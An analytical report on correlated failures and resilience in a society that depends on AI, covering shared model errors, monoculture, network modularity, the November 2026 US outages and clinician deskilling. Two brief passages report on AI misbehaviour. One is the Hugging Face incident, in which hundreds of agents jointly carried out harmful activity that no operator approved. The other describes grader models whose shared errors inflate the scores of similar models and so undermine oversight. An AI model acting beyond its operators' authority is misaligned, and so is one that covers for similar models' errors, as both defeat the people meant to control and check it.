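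When a firm's main AI and its backup fail together, the chance of another joint failure depends on the cause. A coincidence will seldom repeat, while a shared power line can fail again until somebody builds a second one. Wallstreetcn's article gives reasons to expect repeated failures at the Memphis site. People familiar with the site told The Information that its first two data centres opened with a fraction of the spare equipment that other large operators install, so one fault could stop a whole cluster. The builders had also bought equipment to differing specifications, which made the site less stable. Differences between components add resilience only where one can take over from another, which mismatched parts of a single cooling or power system cannot do. SpaceX's new managers are now adding backup power and cooling, and expect to build more slowly as a result.

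### Counting suppliers

Market shares are the most familiar measure of how much a society relies on a few companies. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and its estimates are a year old in a market that changes quickly. It estimated OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023.

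Economists often turn such shares into an effective number of suppliers, which is the number of equally large companies that would give the same concentration:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of company *i*. Menlo's figures give about 3.5, whichever way one divides the remaining 12%. That sounds like a market in which losing one supplier would be painful but bearable. The calculation treats Anthropic and SpaceX as unrelated, however, and a customer who moved from Claude to Grok as a precaution would have had two contracts and, very probably, one power line. Some customers do not even know which model they use, because they buy software from a company that rents the model from someone else. Suppliers' own suppliers are hard to see from outside, which is one reason why financial regulators have begun to write special rules for critical ones.

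### Models that make the same mistakes

Two services that never go down at the same time can still give wrong answers to the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) found this problem in conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case more than a thousand times, far more often than independent errors would produce. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

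Suppose two AI models each get 20 questions in 100 wrong, and an office asks both and sends any disagreement to a member of staff. If the errors are independent and each question has three wrong options, both models will be wrong on about four questions and will choose the same wrong option on one or two. The check then catches more than 90% of the first model's errors. But if both models are wrong on 12 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on nine, then nine of the first model's 20 errors pass the check. Staff will also trust those nine answers more than if only one model had given them.

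Real models are closer to the case where backups fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with one third if the models had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

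More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy and accounts for how confident a model is in each option. Someone buying a backup would naturally choose the best model from a rival company, but that is the kind of backup most likely to share the main model's mistakes.

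Shared errors also weaken AI supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often inflated scores most for models from its own company.

Asking more models does not necessarily produce better answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions about the Colombian legal system and found that, when several were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no one could tell from the votes which one it was.

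Faulty test questions can inflate such figures a little. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, from a set of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. As models improve, faulty questions probably make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", which would make strong models look more alike than they are. But faulty questions cannot explain most of the similarity, since the official answers are usually right.

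### A measure of response diversity for AI

If ecologists are right, two models are useful as backups for each other when they react differently to the same difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took this concept, called response diversity, from resilience research and tried to build a measure that would identify such pairs before they fail. The measure needs only samples of what the models write, with no access to their inner workings and no answer key.

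The method relies on file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns that recur in it. If two texts have similar patterns, compressing them as one file takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. Let *a* be the compressed size of the text that compresses smaller, *b* the compressed size of the other, and *t* the size of the two compressed together. The distance between them is

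$$d = \frac{t - a}{b}$$

Suppose two answers compress to 400 bytes each. If they compress to 640 bytes together, the distance is 240/400 = 0.6, and if they compress to 720, it is 0.8.

Some of that distance comes only from differences in the answers' length and mix of characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps its length and characters but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts would predict. The remainder, which they call inferred generative-process diversity, shows how differently two models construct their answers. The idea is that models that construct answers in the same way will tend to make mistakes in the same places.

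They calculated the measure for all 703 pairs among 38 models, using answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then gave the same models ten unrelated families of tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science, with five attempts at every question. For each pair, they calculated how much more often the two models gave the same wrong answer than chance would produce.

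Pairs of models with more process diversity shared fewer mistakes. Tieman and Markou held constant how much the answers differed in meaning, how accurate the pair was, and how far apart the two models were in accuracy. The remaining rank correlation between process diversity and shared errors averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Squaring the correlation suggests that process diversity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation left over by the other factors. The correlation was negative on all ten families of tests, but on six of them, taken individually, the evidence was too weak to rule out no effect. Difference in meaning, which most people would look at when comparing two chatbots, did not predict fewer shared errors once process diversity was held constant.

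Tieman and Markou tested the practical effect of diversity by having groups of five models vote on answers. They picked the 200 most diverse of about half a million possible groups and compared them with other groups of equal ability. An answer counted if at least three of the five models gave it. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the comparison groups' 12.7. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the benefit largely disappeared. The diverse groups answered fewer questions, and their answers were no more likely to be right.

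The gain is small, and Tieman and Markou suggest this is partly because there is little diversity to choose from. Their 38 models came from 20 providers but gave answers with very similar meanings. They suspect that common training data, similar designs and learning from one another's output have made the models more alike. The comparison was between groups of five models, so it does not show whether a diverse group would beat the best single model, which the vote on Colombian law failed to do.

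The measured effect depends on technical choices. It shrank by about half with better software for holding meaning constant, though two versions of the measure that remove each model's individual habits gave larger effects, which did not shrink with the better software. The effect was also weaker with compression programs that detect less of a text's order.

The largest gap is that Tieman and Markou did not test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. All their evidence comes from single answers to questions with a known solution. An agent reads its own earlier output and messages from other agents, so a bias that several models share could grow with each step. Tieman and Markou mention the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of agents cooperated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and very few refused. Those agents were copies of one another or closely related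 models, and having hundreds of them provided no check.

### The argument over monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same system, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. The main worry is that one failure could affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure, and even when the shared system is better than what it replaces.

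In their model, two firms hire from one pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a common algorithm or with its own recruiters, who are less accurate but make independent mistakes. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it uses its own recruiters instead, it gets an independent assessment of everyone who is left. The following invented scores for the average quality of a hire show how the trap can work.

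| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses recruiters** | 74 | 70 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 78 | 72 |

Suppose two firms each choose between their own recruiters and the same hiring algorithm. If the other firm uses recruiters, a firm's hire scores 78 with the algorithm and 74 with recruiters. If the other firm uses the algorithm, the scores are 72 and 70. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and their hires score 72, though they would have scored 74 if both firms had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The outcome depends on how much more accurate the algorithm is, and both firms gain if its advantage is large enough.

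Kim and colleagues tested the idea on real CVs. They simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of the 20. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too, so the 20% includes both people the models were right to reject and people they rejected because of shared errors. Peng and Garg, whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, argue that monoculture can be good for applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs in the end and those the common system favours can choose between several offers.

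A more general argument for a single system is that testing is expensive, and one system that everybody uses gets more of it than five that few people use. The common-cause formula shows how much quality can matter. Two services that are each down 5% of the time, with a *β* of 10%, are both down for about 62 hours a year. A single service that is down 0.1% of the time is unavailable for less than nine hours. Two services that are each down 1% of the time, with the same *β*, do only about as well as that single service. A small clinic may well be right to choose the best supplier and go without a backup.

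A choice that makes sense for each clinic can still be bad for the country. Suppose a hundred hospitals each lose their AI system for nine hours a year. If they use different systems that fail at different times, a hospital whose system is down can send patients to its neighbours. If they all use the same system, they all lose it during the same nine hours, and no neighbour can help. The average loss per hospital is the same in both cases, so no single hospital has a reason to pay for a different system. A sole supplier's reliability also doesn't protect hospitals from the supplier's own decisions, or from a government ordering it to stop, as happened with ChatGPT in Italy.

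The argument for one good system is therefore strongest when a function can wait, somebody would notice an error, and few institutions would need help at the same moment.

### Deciding how much independence is enough

Counting providers is easy but misleading. By that measure, Claude and Grok counted as two providers on 3 September, and two models that make the same mistakes count as a check on each other. The correlation between their failures is what matters, and it can also be measured, although some kinds are much easier to measure than others.

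Shared errors are easier to test for than other ways that backups can fail together. Before relying on either of two models, an organisation can give both a few thousand of its past cases and count how often they are wrong in the same way. The test has to use the organisation's own work, because models may agree in one field and differ in another, and it has to include cases where people have since established the right answer. The organisation also needs to repeat the test with each new version of either model.

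Shared outages are harder to measure, because a critical service needs such a low *β*. Suppose a hospital has two AI services that are each down 1% of the time, and it accepts two hours a year without either. The formula then gives a maximum *β* of about 1.3%. If a typical outage lasts three hours, each service has about 29 a year, and a *β* of 1.3% means one shared outage every two and a half years. The hospital would need decades of records to tell whether it had reached its target. In practice it can only trace what the two services have in common, such as data centres, power lines, cloud companies and software, but the providers publish little of that.

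The calculation turns a tolerable loss into a required level of independence, which the recovery curve does not do, but someone still has to choose the tolerable loss, here two hours. The choice of fallback can also lower *β* directly. Staff who can do the work by hand share hardly any causes of failure with a data centre, as long as they keep the skill, and a smaller model running on the hospital's own machines would not have been affected by the power cut in Memphis.

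There is only partial evidence that we can predict which backups will fail together. Tieman and Markou showed that measuring models beforehand on unrelated material can predict which ones will make the same mistakes in a test. No comparable study has followed organisations through a real outage to see whether those with more independent backups lost less work. The three-hour outage on 3 September would be a good first case to study, because some firms had a second supplier that worked and others had one that did not.

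## Modularity and how far a failure spreads

Even a function with good backups sometimes fails, and the harm then depends on how many other functions fail with it. Researchers study this by treating a system as a network of nodes, such as ponds, banks or hospitals, connected by links, such as streams, loans or contracts. A network is modular if it divides into fairly separate groups, and the hope is that trouble in one group will mostly stay there.

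### Scoring a network

The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed the usual measure in 2004. Someone first divides the network into groups, and the score compares the links inside those groups with what chance would produce:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *L<sub>c</sub>* is the number of links with both ends in group *c*, and *d<sub>c</sub>* is the number of link ends in that group. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if the same link ends were joined at random, since each end has a *d<sub>c</sub>*/2*m* chance of being in the group. *Q* is 0 when the groups have only as many internal links as chance would give them, and it approaches 1 for a network of many separate clusters. Researchers normally report the highest *Q*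 that any division of the network achieves.

In a simple example, six hospitals are split evenly between two regions. The hospitals within each region all send patients to one another, and one link joins the regions, for a total of 7 links. Each region has 3 internal links and 7 link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² to the modularity score *Q*, which is 0.36 for the two regions together. If all six hospitals then buy their AI from one supplier, the network gains 6 links, for a total of 13. The division with the highest *Q* now groups the supplier with one of the regions. That region has 6 internal links and 16 link ends, the other has 3 and 10, and *Q* falls to about 0.17.

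Mapping only the patient transfers would still give 0.36. Real suppliers can be in the same position. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and stopped work at airlines, banks and hospitals that had little connection to one another.

The score also counts a link that carries two patients a year the same as a link to a supplier every hospital depends on, unless someone assigns weights. Random networks can score well too, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral found in 2004, because a search through enough divisions will find one that scores well by chance. A *Q* of 0.4 therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of random networks of the same size. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in 2007 that the highest-scoring division tends to merge small groups. In a network with a million links,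 it can miss groups with fewer than about 1,400 internal links.

### Springtails in linked habitats

For a long time, the claim that modularity contains damage came from theory. Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Effects of Network Modularity on the Spread of Perturbation Impact in Experimental Metapopulations*. They kept springtails, tiny wingless soil animals, in a network of habitat patches grouped into distinct modules, with links the animals could move along. The team then disturbed the population in one patch and measured how the effect spread within and beyond its module. The modules acted as buffers, so the damage fell mainly on patches in the same module as the disturbed one.

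The team then built a mathematical model to test how widely the result held. Without any disturbance, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total, probably because a patch whose population dwindles by chance refills more slowly when fewer routes lead to it. But with even a small local disturbance, the buffering made up for this loss.

Modularity therefore has a drawback in quiet times, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the kind of disturbance. The one in the experiment began in one place and travelled along the links. Modularity would not have contained a heatwave that struck every patch at once. Hospitals that each ran a separate AI system would face a similar drawback, because they couldn't pool their cases or borrow one another's trained staff as easily. A fault in one system would stay in one hospital, but separate systems would not protect the hospitals from a shock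 that reached them all by some other route.

### Banks and the size of the shock

*Ecology for Bankers*, by Robert May, Simon Levin and George Sugihara, applied the idea to finance a few months before the crisis of 2008. It discussed a study of Fedwire, the system American banks use to pay one another. Thousands of banks used it, but 66 of them accounted for three quarters of the value transferred each day, and 25 of those all dealt with one another. Small banks mostly dealt with these hubs, much as specialist flowers and insects tend to depend on a few generalist partners. At the time, it was unclear whether such a structure would contain a shock or spread it.

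*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models how failures spread between banks. Each bank in its main example has assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks, and capital of 4 to absorb losses. A bank that has lent 5 to each of four others fails if one of them defaults. A bank that has lent 2.5 to each of eight others survives one default but fails after two. More links make each bank safer against a single failure, but once failures start to spread, each bank has more neighbours that might fail. With 1,000 banks and an average of eight loans each, contagion broke out in no more than five of every 1,000 simulations, but whenever it did, every bank failed.

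A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the size of the shock matters. Twelve banks can each absorb a loss of 4. One bank suffers a loss, which the banks connected to it share equally.

| Size of the loss | All twelve banks connected | Three separate groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 each, none fail | 3 each, none fail |
| 30 | 2.5 each, none fail | 7.5 each, four fail |
| 60 | 5 each, all twelve fail | 15 each, four fail |

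Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved a result of this kind in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Below a certain size of shock, a network in which every bank deals with every other is the most stable. Above it, the same network is among the most fragile, and weakly connected ones are more stable. In the example, the separate groups lose fewer banks over the long run only if losses of 60 come more than half as often as losses of 30. It is therefore very hard to say how modular a system should be, because the answer depends on how often large shocks happen, and they are rare.

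Loans between banks were also only part of the danger, and a complete record of them would have missed much of what happened in 2008. *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) describes how a bank in trouble sells assets, which lowers their price and hurts every other bank that holds them, including banks that never lent it anything. Each bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money across many kinds of asset, but if all banks do this, they end up with the same assets and can all fail together. In 2011, Christian Upper of the Bank for International Settlements reviewed simulations based on real lending data and found that contagion through loans alone was unlikely, though possible.

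### Networks that depend on each other

On 28 September 2003 a blackout covered nearly all of Italy. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a failure that spread back and forth between the power and communication networks. Power stations shut down, which cut electricity to communication equipment, and the loss of communications caused more power stations to fail.

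In their model, every node in one network needs a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Suppose a random share of the nodes in the first network fails at the start and a share *p* remains. If the links are random and each node has *k* of them on average, the share *P* that still works once the failures stop satisfies

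$$P = p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right) \ \text{(one network alone)}, \qquad P = p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right)^2 \ \text{(two coupled networks)}$$

With four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. The coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes in each network still work, and a tiny further loss takes the figure to zero. This is a threshold like the ridge between two hollows. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes withstands random failures better than one whose links are spread evenly, but Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for coupled networks.

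Their model leaves out the main purpose of connecting power grids to communications networks, which is to let operators control the grid. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) simulated this in more detail and found that closer coupling made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. Coupling is dangerous if power stations shut down when they lose contact, but it mostly helps if they carry on under local control.

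The same question arises for AI and the infrastructure it runs on. Data centres need electricity, and grid operators have begun to use AI, a two-way dependence that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has described. A grid whose staff can run it with the AI switched off resembles the second kind of power station. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that when few enough nodes depend on the other network, the decline is gradual instead of a sudden collapse. For random networks, one can calculate the share of dependent nodes at which this change happens. This is one of the few cases in this literature where theory gives a definite number for how much fallback is enough, though nobody knows how well it applies to real grids.

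### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November 2026 several large American systems failed within about a week.

| Date | What failed | Explanation from the operator or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A dormant defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | The air traffic control network | A bad router installation on a flawed fibre line |
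| 16 November | Online services at several banks | A "software bug" at JPMorgan Chase |
| Week of 16 November | An internal classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance and technical changes |
| Week of 16 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |

Email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and the failure reached 74 countries. According to Microsoft's incident report of 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft would normally have coped with all three at once, but a hidden defect in Windows made the email servers stop responding under load. The service then automatically moved traffic elsewhere. Such rerouting can overload the remaining servers, as it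 can the remaining lines in a power grid. The report lists fourteen affected services, including Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, which was unavailable to some users because of a fault unrelated to AI.

The air traffic failure is the better lesson in modularity because it spread across most regions of a divided system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) splits high-altitude traffic among 22 regional centres. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that 17 of them became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, and that the government halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The FAA traced the trouble to two remote sites, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had overwhelmed old equipment. Airlines cancelled about 12,462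 flights, though the FAA cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them.

The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the sequence of events on 1 December, as reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians tried to install the Arkansas router on 21 October and failed. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although the fibre line was still faulty. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and the flood of messages spread from there through the network. Controllers saw faults on both their main and backup lines. By Bedford's account, then, the failure spread through a line meant as a backup. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and the maker of the new router has said that it worked as the installer had configured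 it.

The centres controlled separate airspace but shared one message network. The network settled once L3Harris engineers blocked the two sites, in effect restoring the missing modularity by hand. The function that had caused the flood was also running on more than 60 other routers, and the FAA then switched it off there. L3Harris had previously upgraded thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, so its record would have given little reason to expect this failure.

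The system's resilience varied by function. It kept planes safe by stopping new departures for more than four hours. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that controllers landed more than 4,000 planes after the halt without an incident, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

### Whether rushed fixes caused them

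On 18 November, The Washington Sun reported a possible link between some of these failures and AI. According to three people familiar with private talks, bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for security flaws had overwhelmed their systems. AI models had found the flaws, and the organisations knew that attackers had similar tools. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the story and adds a figure from The Wall Street Journal that makes it easier to believe. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

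Several people with some knowledge of the matter support the account. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to botched fixes. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". Bank of America had already disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The strongest support came on 24 November, when Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, publicly blamed the recent banking glitches on AI-driven security patching done in real time (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). An executive has little reason to invent an explanation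 in which the bank broke its own systems, although it does sound better than an attack or carelessness.

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, described the outages more blandly, as separate events associated with "maintenance and technical changes" that nobody had coordinated. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reports that officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from 18 November, six days before Moynihan's remark, rated the newspaper's story misleading because the official explanations contradicted it, and found no proof that AI-driven patching had become a new systemic risk. Some of the contradiction is a matter of wording, since a "software bug" and a "technical change" could both describe a fix that went wrong.

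The evidence is best for the banks, where a chief executive has spoken on the record. It is weaker for the NSA, where it rests on a senator's office and anonymous sources, and poor for Microsoft. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) dates the defect to July, long before the week in question, though the planned maintenance that helped expose it may or may not have been security work. The FAA technicians were in too much of a hurry, but they were rushing to finish an upgrade from copper wire to fibre.

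Even the explanation of the bank outages is incomplete. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) describes technical trouble at JPMorgan Chase that caused delays at other large banks, which would be an ordinary failure spreading along a link. Moynihan's explanation suggests instead that a bank can break its own systems while responding to the same threat as its rivals. Both may be true. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". To settle the question, the banks would have to publish something like Microsoft's incident report, naming the change and the system it broke.

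### Organisations coupled by a shared pressure

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that each outage was distinct and had its own cause. He could be right, and there could still be a reason the outages happened together. Ecologists faced the same puzzle with Canadian lynx, whose populations rise and fall together even when they are too far apart for the animals to mix. In 1953 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that separate populations with the same internal dynamics will be as closely correlated as the weather they experience, even if the animals never mix.

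The pressure to fix flaws could make outages rise at many organisations at once, much as weather can make separate lynx populations rise and fall together. Suppose 100 large organisations each install every fix in a monthly update, and one installation in 100,000 causes a serious outage. With 170 fixes, the group would expect 0.17 such outages a month, or about two a year. With 1,400 fixes, it would expect 1.4 a month. If staff have less time for testing and each fix becomes three times as risky, that rises to 4.2 a month, or about one a week. This could happen even if none of the organisations had a contract with any other, and an investigator who examined the outages one at a time would probably think their causes were unrelated. The failure rates are invented, but the rise in the number of fixes is real.

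A map of contracts would show no link between Bank of America and the NSA, and cutting links would not help them because the pressure does not spread through links. Organisations can protect themselves by separating their own machines, for example by installing a fix on a few of them first and waiting. But waiting leaves the flaw open. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit known flaws. Steinhauer expects the rush to peak and then subside as organisations work through the old flaws. If so, November 2026 was part of an awkward transition, but if AI models keep finding flaws faster than people can safely fix them, it was an early example of a lasting problem.

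This disturbance also doesn't fit the usual idea of AI failure. As far as anyone has reported, the models that found the flaws worked well, without stopping or giving wrong answers. The speed of their work strained the organisations around them. Several models sharing the same errors is a different concern, but a list of suppliers will not reveal that either.

If the pressure is real, outages should become more frequent as the number of fixes rises, cluster in the days after large updates, and affect organisations that install fixes quickly more often than those that wait. Researchers could test this with the logs organisations already keep of their changes and outages, but the organisations would have to share them.

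### Modularity as a criterion

Anyone with a dependency map can compute *Q* in seconds, before anything fails. Banks in the European Union come closest to having such a map, because since January 2025 they have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Few other sectors have one, and a register of contracts may still leave out the model inside a piece of software or the power line behind a data centre. Leaving a supplier out of the map of the six hospitals more than doubles their score.

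No one has established a safe level of *Q*, and the bank models suggest that there is no general one, because the structure that contains a large shock does worse in a medium one. Where the map exists, it would be more useful to remove each supplier from it in turn and count the functions that stop, which is close to the N−1 test for power grids. For the six hospitals, six functions stop when the AI supplier fails, and usually one stops when a hospital fails.

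The springtail experiment is good laboratory evidence for the prediction that modules contain a local disturbance. In finance, Minoiu, Kang and colleagues (2015) found that a banking crisis was more likely in a country whose financial links to the rest of the world had been growing, after allowing for the state of its economy. They measured how connected countries were, which is related to modularity but different from it. No comparable evidence exists yet for AI services.

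The FAA's experience suggests measuring how long it takes to find a faulty part and cut it off from the rest, which may be easier to measure than *Q* and perhaps more useful. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long to do this. An organisation can time this in a drill, as it would a fire evacuation, without a complete map of its dependencies. Whether a fast time in a drill predicts one in a real outage would also need testing.

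## Slow variables such as human skill

While an AI system is down, people have to do its work another way or leave it undone. The number of people who can still do the work is a slow variable in the ecologists' sense. It depends on years of hiring, training and practice, and it can shrink unnoticed for a long time while the AI runs well.

### How a clear lake turns murky

The standard example of a slow variable comes from a lake surrounded by farms. Rain washes some of the phosphorus in fertiliser and manure into the water, where it feeds algae. Much of the phosphorus stays in the soil and builds up over decades, so the runoff carries more of it. Some of what reaches the lake settles into the mud, and the water can stay clear while this happens. Then a flood brings in a large dose and the algae bloom. When they die and sink, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Mud without oxygen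 releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain that positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, can give an ecosystem two stable states.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock published a simple model of this in 1999. Let *x* be the phosphorus in the water, *a* the yearly inflow and *b* the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus through its outlet and into the mud. In scaled units,

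$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - b\,x + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

The last term is the release from the mud, which is tiny in clear water, then climbs steeply and levels off. The inflow creeps up over decades as the soil fills, while the water responds within a few years. With *b* = 0.55, the model gives these results:

| Yearly inflow | Phosphorus in the clear lake | Threshold | Largest sudden dose the lake survives |
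|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.070 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.080 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Someone who sampled only the water would see phosphorus rise from 0.13 to 0.26, a small change given that a murky lake has a level above 1. Over the same period the lake loses about 70% of its capacity to absorb a flood. Above an inflow of about 0.083, the clear state disappears and the lake turns murky without any flood.

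Once the mud is releasing phosphorus, cutting the inflow back to its old level does not clear the water. The lake was once safely clear at an inflow of 0.055, but now it stays murky until the inflow falls below about 0.047. If the lake loses phosphorus more slowly, with *b* below 0.5, no cut in the inflow is enough. Real lakes behave similarly. The underwater plants of Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands vanished around 1970 as phosphorus rose, and returned in the 1990s only after it had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

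Carpenter and Turner (2000) called such fast and slow variables *Hares and Tortoises*. Brian Walker and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that people mostly care about the fast ones, such as clean water or this year's harvest. This focus also affects how people explain a collapse. Hughes and colleagues (2013) warn that people can easily blame a sudden shift on a recent event, such as an exceptionally dry year, when slow processes had been wearing down the system's resilience.

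### Four candidates for AI dependence

Four quantities could be slow variables in a society that uses AI, like the phosphorus in soil. They are the share of staff who can do a task unaided, the number of beginners taken on, the number of manual procedures staff still use, and the number of officials who can judge whether an AI's output is right. All four can decline for years without affecting daily work. The evidence is much better for the first two than for the others.

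Manual procedures are the easiest to count. A hospital can list the tasks for which it still has paper forms and record when staff last used them. Irish hospitals went back to pen and paper after criminals disabled their computers in May 2021. Paper could replace the software because doctors and nurses were still making the decisions. If software had been making some of those decisions, paper forms would have been little help, so a count of procedures is of little use without a count of the people who can carry them out.

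Most data on officials' skills don't measure whether they would notice a wrong answer from AI. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that 70% of the government bodies answering its survey saw a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI, but that describes a shortage of people to build and buy it. A more direct measure would be to give officials AI-written assessments with known errors and count how many errors they find.

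### Doctors working without their AI

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

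Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that used the AI on some days and not on others, so the team could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

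The study was not a randomised test of deskilling, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The effect of a heavier workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the drop. Even when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rate.

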